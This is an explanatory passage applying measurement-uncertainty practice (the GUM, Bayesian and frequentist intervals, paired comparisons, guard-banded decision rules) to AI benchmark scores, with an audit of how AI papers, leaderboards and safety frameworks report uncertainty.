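The example's result is 0.706 ± 0.086, an interval from 0.62 to 0.79 with a level of confidence of about 95 percent. To a frequentist, this percentage means that if evaluators used the method many times, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true value. To a Bayesian, it is the probability that this model's accuracy lies between 0.62 and 0.79, given what the evaluator knows.

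CCT (2014), a talk to the international Consultative Committee for Thermometry, explains the difference with a coin toss. Most people put the probability of heads at 50 percent before the toss, and they still do afterward while the coin is hidden under a hand, even though the outcome is fixed and they only lack information about it. A strict frequentist gives a probability only before the toss. Likewise, a frequentist holds that the finished interval from 0.62 to 0.79 already either contains the true value or does not.

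Bayesians start from a prior distribution, representing what they know before the measurement, and update it with the data to get a posterior distribution. They take a credible interval from the posterior, whereas frequentists calculate a confidence interval. Suppose tests of an earlier version of the example's model suggest an accuracy of 0.65 with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. Combining that prior with the new result of 0.706 (standard uncertainty 0.043), each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives 0.682 with a standard uncertainty of 0.033. The smaller uncertainty is justified only if the earlier version is a good guide to the new one.

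### How the GUM mixes the two

The GUM derives Type A uncertainties from observed frequencies and Type B uncertainties from degrees of belief, and accepts both as recognized interpretations of probability (clause 3.3.5). In both cases, it treats the distributions as models of the state of our knowledge (clause 4.1.6).

Bich (2014), who led the working group responsible for the GUM, called its treatment of uncertainty ambiguous in *Revision of the GUM*. The GUM defines uncertainty as the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, which is a Bayesian idea. But the usual calculation is essentially frequentist. It estimates how much the result would scatter across repeated measurements, and the estimate has degrees of freedom because it is itself uncertain.

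The example's budget contains both ideas. The ±0.03 limits for the harness are a belief, but the evaluator could give them 8 degrees of freedom, as if they came from a sample. Supplement 1 (JCGM, 2008) applies Bayesian statistics to every input and has no degrees of freedom for Type B entries. An evaluator who doubts the limits uses a slightly wider distribution instead. If the half-width could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04, the harness uncertainty rises from 0.0173 to 0.0176.

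### The same readings, two standard uncertainties

For the average of n repeated observations with standard deviation s, the GUM's standard uncertainty is s/√n. Supplement 1 starts from a prior that favours no particular average or spread, and the posterior for the true average is then a scaled t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The variance of a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom is ν/(ν − 2), so the standard uncertainty becomes:

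u = (s/√n) × √[(n − 1)/(n − 3)]

The table gives both versions in multiples of s.

| Observations (n) | u, GUM | u, Supplement 1 | Ratio | Half-width of 95% interval, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | Undefined | – | 2.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.37 |

The 95 percent intervals agree because both methods allow for the uncertainty in s. The GUM uses a larger coverage factor (2.78 for five observations), while Supplement 1 uses a larger standard uncertainty. With three observations, the t-distribution has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, but the interval is still finite.

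Suppose the example's five runs passed 273, 279, 280, 281 and 287 of the 400 items, and the evaluator kept only these totals. The average score is 0.700 and the standard deviation s is 0.0125. The standard uncertainty from run noise is 0.0056 under the GUM and 0.0079 under Supplement 1, but the 95 percent interval is ±0.016 under both. Multiplying the GUM's figure by 2 without checking the degrees of freedom gives ±0.011, and such intervals contain the true value only about 88 percent of the time. Doubling the Supplement 1 figure gives ±0.016, which is about right.

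The conflict nearly disappears if the evaluator keeps the individual marks. Pooling the scatter within all 400 items gives 1,600 degrees of freedom, and the ratio between the two methods falls to 1.0006. Even with just the totals, the combined uncertainty of the narrow claim would rise only from 0.021 to 0.022.

The choice between the frequentist and Bayesian readings matters more when a row of the budget is estimated from only a few whole-benchmark scores, as the prompt row is. Accelerate Bench ran each coding agent three times, so an evaluator who had only an agent's three total scores could not use Supplement 1 to calculate the standard uncertainty from run-to-run variation.

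### The attempted revision

The working group decided to remove the inconsistency by making the GUM Bayesian throughout. Estler, Elster and colleagues (2012) announced the plan that October in *Revision of the ‘Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement’*, published in *Metrologia*. Slides from Japan's national metrology institute (AIST, 2016) summarize the reasons: probability meant different things in Type A and Type B evaluations, the GUM conflicted with its own supplements and with the international vocabulary, and Bayesian statistics could resolve these conflicts.

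The group had surveyed users between February and June 2012. In *Report on the GUM Online Survey*, Bich (2012) counted 200 visitors, of whom about 60 typically answered an open question. About a fifth of respondents recognized the conflict between the two views of probability as a problem that needed solving. About a quarter understood the proposal to make Type A evaluations Bayesian, and almost all of those supported it. Bich warned that 60 people could not represent all users, but concluded that the plan needed no drastic changes.

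In 2014 Bich described the expected effects to the thermometry committee. Every Type A uncertainty from more than three observations would grow by the factor above. Effective degrees of freedom and the Welch-Satterthwaite formula would no longer be needed. The division into Type A and Type B would lose its scientific basis, though the group would keep it for other reasons.

The revised text would also give coverage intervals that don't assume a normal distribution, based on Chebyshev's or Gauss's inequality. For 95 percent coverage, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, requires a coverage factor of 4.47. Gauss's, which assumes a single central peak, requires 2.98. With a t-distribution for the prompt wordings, the example's combined uncertainty is 0.046, so the intervals would be ±0.21 and ±0.14 instead of ±0.086.

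JCGM circulated a committee draft to its member organizations and the national metrology institutes in December 2014 (Bich, Cox and Michotte, *Towards a new GUM*, 2016). The great majority of comments strongly opposed replacing the existing text. Meija's *Guides in Metrology*, written for the chemists' union IUPAC, lists ISO and the national institutes of the United States, Germany, Canada and France among those with opinions similar to IUPAC's.

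Many critics saw too little reason to change and thought the cost to calibration and testing laboratories would be disproportionate. Some also raised the problem of very small degrees of freedom, which laboratories sometimes cannot avoid. AIST also lists complaints about an unclear transition period, too few examples and poor agreement with existing ISO and IEC standards. Some supporters suggested publishing the draft as a supplement instead.

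The working group suspended the draft after its meetings in June and October 2015. According to JCGM's *Minutes of the meeting held on Monday 15 May 2017* (2017), the group had received more than 1,000 comments, some of them duplicates, and Bich thought the text needed "a radical revamp, if not a complete rewrite". The group was also perceived to have lost credibility, so it gave priority to a guide on measurement models that was more likely to be accepted.

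At the 2017 meeting, JCGM backed a "new perspective" in which the old GUM would become one part of a suite of documents of equal rank, and asked its member organizations to approve the principle by the end of July. The suite was renamed later that year. This kept the 2008 text in use and left the conflict unresolved. According to the minutes, the GUM and its supplements can give different results for the same problem.

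JCGM's 2023 introduction to the suite describes both methods and lets the user choose between them. An evaluator can supply standard uncertainties, with degrees of freedom where appropriate, or a joint probability distribution for the inputs. The draft amendment of July 2025 came from a separate problem, the treatment of strongly nonlinear models.

### Consistency or coverage

Bich argues for a fully Bayesian GUM on grounds of coherence. If an uncertainty describes someone's knowledge of the measurand, it is odd to attach a second uncertainty to it. A Bayesian also needs only one kind of probability for repeated readings, specifications and expert judgement, so the sum of Type A and Type B variances has a clear meaning.

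Willink and White, in *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, argue that a method's value to science is its long-run success rate. In their example, a manufacturer sells biscuits in 200-gram packets, and the law limits how often a packet may be slightly underweight. A manufacturer that overstates the uncertainty of its scales gives away biscuits, and one that understates it risks prosecution. An organization that publishes hundreds of AI scores a year is in a similar position, because readers can reasonably expect about 95 percent of its intervals to contain the true value.

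The CCT talk includes simulations by Willink that estimate the sum of two quantities from a few readings of each and count how often each method's interval contains the true sum. The GUM's method, with the Welch-Satterthwaite formula, was always closer to 95 percent than Supplement 1, whose intervals were too wide. The difference shrinks with more readings. With ten readings of each quantity and equal scatter, the GUM's coverage factor is 2.10 and the equivalent factor under Supplement 1 is about 2.25. The Supplement 1 interval is therefore 7 percent wider and contains the true sum about 96 percent of the time, which is a minor and conservative error.

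Supplement 1 can also produce intervals that never contain the measurand. The talk cites a nonlinear example of this by Blair Hall from 2008. The same failure could occur when an evaluator estimates the size of the gap between two prompt wordings, ignoring which is better, and the wordings are equally good, so the true gap is zero. The simulation draws possible differences and drops their signs, so every draw is above zero. The symmetric interval leaves out the lowest 2.5 percent of the draws, so it always starts above zero and misses the true value, however much data the evaluator collects.

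In this case the shortest interval solves most of the problem. If the observed difference is normally distributed, that interval starts at zero whenever the difference is less than about two standard uncertainties, which happens about 96 percent of the time. But an evaluator has to notice the problem to choose the right interval, and for other models the shortest interval may not help.

Bayesians reply that their interval describes what someone should believe given the prior and the data, and that they never promised a 95 percent success rate for one fixed true value. If the true values vary as the prior describes, 95 percent of the credible intervals contain them. The CCT talk accepts this and notes that simulations with a fixed measurand naturally favour the frequentist method, but it still objects that a physical constant does not vary.

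That objection is weaker for AI models. If an evaluator tests fifty models, a prior could describe the actual spread of their accuracies. The credible intervals could then contain the true accuracy at the stated rate across the fifty models but do poorly for an unusual one, and an unusually capable model may be the one readers most want to know about.

Others prefer to match the method to the problem. The CCT talk concludes that metrologists need both approaches. It also argues that anyone who adopts Bayesian statistics should use real prior information, an advantage that Supplement 1 gives up for Type A evaluations. Antonio Possolo of the US standards institute NIST has worked along similar lines, and AIST's 2016 slides list NIST's Technical Note 1900 (2015) as an effort, independent of JCGM, to promote Bayesian and Monte Carlo methods. When laboratories choose their own methods, two of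 them can report different standard uncertainties for the same data, so each has to name its method.

In the example, the two readings give almost the same interval, about ±0.09. The choice between them matters much more when there are few data and the prior is informative.

### Priors in HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian statistics for AI evaluations with few data points. Agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars per task, and the usual standard errors are unreliable with fewer than 20 to 30 results.

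HiBayES is a multilevel version of the GLMM, the regression on log-odds that NIST tested. It groups results by, for example, model, subject area and benchmark. Each group's success rate comes from a distribution shared with related groups, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another, an effect called partial pooling. The analyst sets priors, including one for how much the groups differ, and after fitting reports the shortest 95 percent interval of the posterior.

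In one test, Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. Their Bayesian estimates were 0.47 for coding (95 percent interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Multiplying the ordinary standard errors by 1.96 gives almost the same intervals, 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.83 to 0.85, because the prior has very little influence with this many items. Luettgau and colleagues argue that ordinary standard errors are much narrower and would produce overconfident claims, but they compare a 95 percent interval with a single standard error.

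The Bayesian estimate of overall performance is halfway between the two subject scores, whereas the average over all items would be about 0.78 because reasoning has five times as many items as the other subject. This difference is a choice of measurand rather than an advantage of Bayesian statistics, since a frequentist analysis can also average the two subject scores.

The prior would matter if each subject had 20 items. This analysis uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between subjects on the log-odds scale. This prior implies differences of a few percentage points between subjects, but coding and reasoning differ by 37. Suppose a model passed 9 of 20 coding items and 17 of 20 reasoning items, for raw scores of 0.45 and 0.85. With the published priors, a rough calculation gives estimates of about 0.63 and 0.65, which nearly erases the difference. With a scale of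 1 instead of 0.1, the estimates would be about 0.50 and 0.78.

Neither pair of estimates is clearly wrong. Strong pooling is reasonable if the analyst has good grounds to expect similar scores, and it protects against reading too much into a lucky result on 20 items. But the prior, not the data, determines whether the model appears better at reasoning than at coding.

The largest test used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with four models and ten repeats per task. It produced 11,650 results, which are sparse only for individual tasks. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed, and a statistical model that gave each task its own success rate predicted the results better than one that did not. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

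The same analysis reports effects of reasoning effort for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview that are "not different from 0". The evaluators ran each model at only one effort setting, so the data contain no information about what more effort would do. The estimates must come mainly from the prior, which is centred on zero, and a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that reasoning effort made no difference.

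Luettgau and colleagues treat two models' performance as equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model passes 5 of 10 tasks, which with a flat prior gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.77, and another passes 300 of 1,000, for an interval from 0.27 to 0.33. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, although the first model's interval is wide because there is little data, and that model could easily be twice as good.

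Luettgau and colleagues answer the charge of subjectivity by noting that a stated prior is open to criticism. They recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates scores from the priors alone to see whether they look plausible. Such a check would show that the priors in the coding and reasoning analysis allow little difference between subjects. But it cannot show how much the final estimates depend on the priors, and the paper does not repeat its analyses with different priors. None of its three use cases tests whether the method recovers the full-data result from a small sample.

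As a sensitivity analysis, an evaluator with few data points can refit the statistical model with one prior several times wider and another several times narrower. If the estimates barely change, the report needs only a sentence on the choice of prior. If they change as much as in the 20-item case, the evaluator should publish the results under each prior along with the raw counts, so that readers with different prior knowledge can judge the results.

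## Comparing models and testing a score against a threshold

People mostly need a score's uncertainty to make a decision, such as which of two models to buy or whether a model needs extra safeguards. The example's corrected score is 0.706, with a standard uncertainty of 0.041 (0.0415 before rounding). Suppose a second model has a raw score of 0.715, which the same grader correction raises to 0.724. The second model leads by 0.018, and a buyer wants to know whether that lead is real.

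### The uncertainty of a difference

The difference D between the two scores is a measurement model with sensitivity coefficients of +1 and −1, so the covariance term in the law of propagation becomes negative:

u²(D) = u²(Y₁) + u²(Y₂) − 2r × u(Y₁) × u(Y₂)

If both scores have the same uncertainty u and their correlation is r, then u(D) = u × √[2(1 − r)]. In the example, u(D) is 0.059 if the scores are independent and 0.032 if their correlation is 0.7.

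Two models' scores on the same evaluation are usually correlated because the models are tested under the same conditions. If the 400 items are unusually hard, both scores fall, and subtracting one from the other removes only the part of the effect they share. For example, a wording that raises one model's score by three points and the other's by one still shifts the difference by two.

The table is for an evaluator who tested both models with the same items, prompt, harness and grader. The correlations are invented, and the rival's uncertainties are assumed to equal the first model's.

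| Source | Contribution to each score | Correlation between models | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0202 | 0.7 | 0.0156 |
| Prompt wording | 0.0184 | 0.6 | 0.0165 |
| Items × wordings | 0.0102 | 0.5 | 0.0102 |
| Runs | 0.0066 | 0 | 0.0093 |
| Harness | 0.0204 | 0.6 | 0.0182 |
| Grader's two rates | 0.0203 | Nearly 1 | 0.0009 |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | **0.041** | **0.7** | **0.032** |

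Run noise never cancels because each model makes its own attempts. The grader's contribution almost disappears if its error rates are the same for both models, because a mistake in estimating those rates shifts both corrected scores by nearly the same amount. The evaluator could estimate the item and wording correlations by running the rival model on all six wordings, but must judge the harness correlation until someone tries a second harness.

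The rival's lead is about half the standard uncertainty of the difference. If we treat the difference as normally distributed, there is about a 71 percent chance that the rival is better. That is a reason to choose it if the two models cost the same, but not enough for its developer to claim that it is better.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. With k = 2, the intervals of two such models overlap until the scores are 0.166 apart. But the difference exceeds twice its standard uncertainty once it passes 0.117 if the scores are independent, or 0.064 if their correlation is 0.7.

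### Paired analysis

For the item and run components, the evaluator can avoid estimating a correlation by using a paired analysis, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each of the 400 items. The standard uncertainty of the average difference is the standard deviation of the 400 differences divided by √400.

With one run per item, each difference is −1, 0 or 1, and only items on which the models disagree affect the average. Suppose the first model passes 280 items and the rival 286. The rival passes 38 items that the first model fails, and the first model passes 32 that the rival fails. If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of items, then:

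D = (b − c)/n

u(D) = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The raw difference is 6/400, or 0.015, with a standard uncertainty of 0.021. Treating the two scores as independent would give an uncertainty of 0.032. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which deals with leaderboards, cites a 1947 note by Quinn McNemar on this problem of differences between correlated proportions.

A paired analysis requires results for each item, which leaderboards often omit. A reader with only two totals can assume independence, which usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference if the models answered the same items. But if the models ran in different harnesses, the harness effect does not cancel and may favour one of them.

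### A grader that favours one model's style

The grader row is close to zero only if the grader's error rates are the same for both models. In the earlier example, the two models were equally accurate, but the second model's wrong answers were more persuasive, so correcting both scores with one set of error rates created a false lead of about 0.035. That lead is larger than the standard uncertainty of the difference, and more items or runs would not reduce it, because the grader's preference affects the second model's answers on every item.

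The remedy is to mark 200 answers from each model by hand and correct each model's score with the rates measured on its own answers. The two sets of rates then have independent errors, so the grader's contribution to the uncertainty of the difference rises from 0.001 to 0.029, and the total uncertainty rises from 0.032 to 0.043.

### Ranking many models

A leaderboard of 15 models allows 105 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would produce about five false differences on average.

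Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) replace each model's rank with an interval in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They run paired tests between models, correct for the number of tests, and count how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. If three of the other 14 models are significantly better and ten are significantly worse, the model ranks fourth or fifth.

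The method was applied to published MMLU results for 15 models, with 57 subjects, 100 questions sampled from each subject, and 100 prompt variants. The average difference between two models is the same however the results are grouped, but its uncertainty depends on what the analyst treats as the unit of analysis.

| Unit of comparison | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination of subject, question and prompt | 570,000 | Models clearly separated |
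| Prompt variant, averaged over all questions | 100 | Almost the same separation |
| Subject, averaged over its questions and prompts | 57 | Rank intervals overlap; three models could be fourth |

The models stayed clearly separated when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 randomly chosen prompts, so the smaller number of subjects does not explain the overlap. The order of the models changes from subject to subject. Pairing removes the effect of a subject that is hard for every model, but not the effect of one model being stronger in law and another in medicine.

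The first two analyses support claims about these questions or about new prompts, while only the third supports a claim about new subjects. For that claim, the analyst must assume that MMLU's subjects resemble a random sample, although the benchmark's makers chose them. The evaluator in the example has the same problem if the 400 items come from a few topics, because the paired uncertainty of 0.021 would then be too small for a claim about other topics.

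A clear difference between models can also be too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini required a lead of more than two percentage points, rank intervals overlapped in all three analyses. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, the tests barely distinguished the models. Removing those subjects makes the ranking easier to read, but it also changes the measurand to performance on subjects that distinguish these particular models.

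The rank intervals in the table have 95 percent coverage for each model individually. A buyer who picks the top model after seeing the results needs intervals that cover all the true ranks at once, and those are wider. The study used one benchmark, so it doesn't show how much rankings change on others.

### Testing a score against a limit

Suppose a developer decides that a model with an accuracy above 0.75 on this kind of task is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The example's model scored 0.706, but its true accuracy could be above 0.75.

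Manufacturers and regulators often face this problem, for instance when they check mercury in waste water against a legal maximum. JCGM covers it in a 2012 guide to conformity assessment, numbered JCGM 106:2012. For a normal distribution and an upper limit T, the chance that the true value exceeds the limit is:

P = 1 − Φ[(T − y)/u]

Here y is the measured value and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, (0.75 − 0.706)/0.0415 is 1.06, so P is about 14 percent.

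Whether 14 percent is acceptable depends on the decision rule, which documents how uncertainty will affect the choice to accept or reject. The simplest rule compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. JCGM calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, and notes that the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50 percent when the measured value is close to the limit. For this reason, users of the rule often also set a maximum for the uncertainty.

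A stricter rule accepts only values some distance inside the limit. The gap between the limit and the highest acceptable value is a guard band. To hold the chance of exceeding the limit to 5 percent, the guard band has to be 1.64 standard uncertainties wide:

highest acceptable score = 0.75 − 1.64 × 0.0415 = 0.68

The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. In JCGM's example, police use a radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2 percent and want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit, so they issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more. The table applies four rules to the example.

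| Decision rule | Highest score treated as below the limit | Largest chance of being above it | Decision for 0.706 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band of 2u inside the limit, the default in the standard ISO 14253-1 | 0.67 | 2.3% | Add safeguards |
| Guard band of 1.64u inside the limit | 0.68 | 5% | Add safeguards |
| Simple acceptance | 0.75 | 50% | No extra safeguards |
| Guard band of 1.64u outside the limit | 0.82 | 95% | No extra safeguards |

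The rule that protects drivers from unfair tickets would be a poor choice for testing dangerous capabilities, because it would require near-certainty that a model is dangerous before anyone acts.

JCGM defines the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting something that breaks the limit, and the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting something within it. Here, the public suffers most of the harm from the first mistake, and the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards after the second. For a fixed uncertainty, reducing one risk increases the other. In another of JCGM's examples, a factory makes resistors of which 10 percent are out of tolerance. Testing with a narrow guard band cuts the out-of-tolerance share to about 1 percent of the resistors shipped, but seven of every 16 rejected resistors are good.

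The resistor calculation depends on knowing how the factory's output varies. AI developers release too few models, and change them too much, to have a comparable distribution. They can still calculate the chance that one model exceeds the limit, such as the 14 percent above.

To pass the 5 percent rule with the example model's score of 0.706, a developer would have to reduce the standard uncertainty to 0.027. Reporting the mean of all six wordings reduces it only to 0.036, which leaves an 11 percent chance of being above the limit. The narrow claim about these 400 items, with one prompt and one harness, has an uncertainty of 0.021 and would pass, with about a 2 percent chance of being above the limit. But people who misuse the model will choose their own questions, prompts and software, and the narrow claim doesn't cover those conditions.

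A guard band also doesn't correct for bias. JCGM assumes the measurer has already corrected for every significant systematic effect. If the limit concerns what a skilled user could get from the model, a score from ordinary prompts is too low, and the real chance of exceeding 0.75 is higher than 14 percent.

JCGM treats the limit as a fixed number and keeps doubts about where it should be set separate from measurement uncertainty. For AI, these doubts may be larger than the measurement uncertainty, because nobody knows precisely which benchmark score corresponds to a real danger.

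### Decision rules in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Wrongly placing a model above or below such a threshold could have serious consequences, so a decision rule is useful when a score is close to it.

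The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment under the existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". This works like a guard band, but the sentence gives no width.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold for AI research ability. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic added a caveat about "confidently ruling out" the threshold. A decision rule would specify how confident the company had to be. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy around reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". AiNews reports that Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" as a central problem with its original idea of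 using predefined thresholds to coordinate action across the industry.

OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capability is also a description, not a number. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI first judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach this level, then collected more evidence. In September it wrote in *Path to Astra*, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". JCGM's guide allows taking another measurement as a third option alongside accepting and rejecting. But an outsider can't tell from "might reach" and "now believe" what probability would have triggered the stronger safeguards. Those safeguards include new monitoring, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face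 breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts its computing overhead at about 20 percent.

None of these statements gives a measured value, an uncertainty and an acceptable chance of error, though the companies may have more specific rules in their internal procedures. If a score can represent the threshold, a developer could state its rule in one sentence: "We apply the stronger safeguards unless the corrected score plus 1.64 standard uncertainties is below 0.75." For thresholds like OpenAI's, evaluators would first have to agree on a measurable quantity. Until then, a developer could at least publish its estimated probability that the model meets the threshold's description, and the probability at which it would act.

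InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The numerical limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity falls as models improve, so a perplexity limit would be a minimum value, with the guard band above it.

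OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If two companies calculate perplexity on different texts, their values estimate different measurands, and a shared limit would be stricter for one company than for the other, however wide the guard band.

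## How AI reports state uncertainty, against metrological norms

The example's budget now has seven rows and a total, but most readers of a capability score see only the score, sometimes with a number after a ± sign. Metrologists have detailed rules for what else to report.

### What a laboratory has to report

JCGM advises laboratories to report too much information rather than too little. A report should explain how the laboratory calculated the result, list every component of uncertainty and how it was evaluated, and give the source of every correction. JCGM suggests checking whether someone else could update the result if new data appeared.

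A laboratory that reports an expanded uncertainty needs to define the measurand fully, give the result as y ± U, and state the coverage factor k and the approximate level of confidence, explaining how it arrived at that level. A detailed report also lists the inputs, their degrees of freedom and correlations, and the measurement model. If the model is too complex to write as an equation, JCGM accepts a reference to the computer program, which suits evaluation software.

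JCGM also advises against writing a standard uncertainty after a ± sign, because readers traditionally take ± to mean an interval with a high level of confidence. GPT-6 Astra's computer-use score of 90.82 ± 1.79 percent is easy to misread this way, because 1.79 is one standard deviation between runs. A 95 percent interval for the average of the five runs would be about ± 2.2 points, and wider if it also allowed for the choice of tasks. JCGM's compact alternative puts the standard uncertainty in parentheses, so the example's score becomes 0.706(41).

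"Confidence interval" is also the wrong name for the example's interval, because JCGM reserves that term for cases where every component comes from a Type A evaluation, and the harness row is Type B. The neutral phrase is "level of confidence".

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard that accredited testing and calibration laboratories must follow, requires them to identify the significant contributors to uncertainty, according to PJLA's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17025 Clauses 7.6 and 7.7*, a summary by an accreditation body. UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty in Testing* explains that evaluating uncertainty and reporting it are separate duties. Calibration laboratories must always report it. Testing laboratories must report it when it matters to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks, or when it affects whether something meets a specification limit.

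ILAC (2021), the worldwide association of accreditation bodies, calls this a strict requirement and encourages testing laboratories to report uncertainty routinely. A capability evaluation is closer to a test than to a calibration, since it has no reference standard. But an accredited laboratory that sold capability scores would still nearly always have to report their uncertainty, because customers use the scores to compare models or to check whether a model meets a threshold. A developer that publishes its own scores has no such duty unless it seeks accreditation.

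JCGM accepts everyday measurements with no stated uncertainty, such as those made on a shop scale. This works because the scale undergoes periodic calibration or legal inspection, and users can find in its specification how far off it could be. Benchmarks have no equivalent of these checks or of the specification.

### A checklist for a capability score

The table turns these requirements into entries that a reader can look for in an AI report.

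| Entry | What it means for an AI score | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The items, prompts, harnesses and grader that the claim covers, and how cheating counts | JCGM |
| Value and expanded uncertainty | Both on the same scale, with at most two significant digits in the uncertainty | JCGM, ILAC |
| Coverage factor and level of confidence | k, the approximate percentage, and how the evaluator determined it | JCGM, ILAC |
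| Components | Every source of uncertainty, its size, and whether the evaluation was Type A or Type B | JCGM |
| Corrections | The raw score, each correction and its source | JCGM |
| Correlations | Between inputs, and between scores reported together | JCGM |
| Measurement model | An equation or the evaluation code | JCGM |
| Omissions | Any component that the evaluator could not evaluate | ILAC |
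| Decision rule | How uncertainty affects a pass or fail, if there is a limit | ISO/IEC 17025 |

AI evaluators can easily overlook the correlations between scores, for example when they correct several scores with the same grader error rates.

The omissions entry takes the least effort. ILAC suggests that a laboratory unable to evaluate a component, such as sampling, should say in the test report that the stated uncertainty excludes it. According to NIST's draft benchmark guidance, an analysis might not account for prompt format. An accredited laboratory following ILAC's suggestion would state that omission next to the score.

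### What papers and leaderboards disclose

The most careful audit of research papers is Anand's, which covers papers that use a language model as the judge to compare AI systems. Five search queries, fixed in advance, retrieved 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026. Anand sampled 320, a language model successfully coded 312 of them, and 227 of those reported a judged comparison.

| Disclosure | Share of the 227 papers |
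|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 91.2% |
| States the number of items | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Gives the judge's exact version | 38.8% |
| States whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Controls the order in which the judge sees answers | 15.9% |

(The table's caption in the paper says 92 papers, but the percentages fit counts out of 227.)

The abstract gives different figures for repetition, 16.7 and 20.0 percent. These represent five and six papers out of 30, a subset that a person coded without seeing the automated answers. Five out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 34 percent, so the figure from 227 papers, with an interval of about 15 to 25 percent, is the better estimate. Anand considers even that figure an upper bound, because some papers repeated their calls only to swap the order of the answers.

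The abstract also reports that 46 to 67 percent of papers give some kind of uncertainty. The upper figure would match 20 of the 30 hand-checked papers. This is a low bar, because a confidence interval, a standard deviation or a significance test is enough. A paper that reports the spread of three reruns on the same items counts, although it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items and judge. Far fewer than half of these papers could fill in the components row of the checklist.

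*Evaluation Cards* describes a platform that audits published results rather than papers, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Its main finding is that the measurand is usually not fully specified. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, and 93.9 percent lack the temperature. Every agent benchmark result lacks both the evaluation plan and the limits.

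The gap looks worst in developers' own reports. The platform has results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries include none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries include 16.6 percent of them on average. The zero may partly reflect how the platform gathers data. It relies on converters, leaderboard scrapes and volunteer contributions, so it could miss a temperature mentioned only in the text of a developer's system card (the safety and capability report published with a model).

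Outside checks are also rare, since 98.2 percent of the pairs have a score from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Without stated uncertainties, readers cannot tell how many of those 94 differences are larger than measurement uncertainty would explain.

### What benchmarks account for

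An evaluator who follows a benchmark's standard procedure inherits its gaps. Messing checked which sources of variance six widely used benchmarks account for.

| Benchmark | Items | Prompt | Temperature | Judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| SWE-bench | No | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| ARC-AGI | No | No | No | Not applicable | No |
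| AILuminate | Yes | No | No | Uses several judges | No |
| AlpacaEval | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes | No | No | Not applicable | No |

Messing is affiliated with MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, but the table does not present it very favorably. By Messing's account, AILuminate gives an interval for the uncertainty from the choice of items and uses a panel of judges to reduce grader error. A panel reduces the error from any one judge, but readers still don't know how much error remains.

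The label "not applicable" is too lenient for Chatbot Arena, where people vote instead of a model judge, because voters also differ in their judgments. Messing cites a finding by Huang and colleagues (2026) that removing fewer than ten of roughly 60,000 votes changed which model ranked first.

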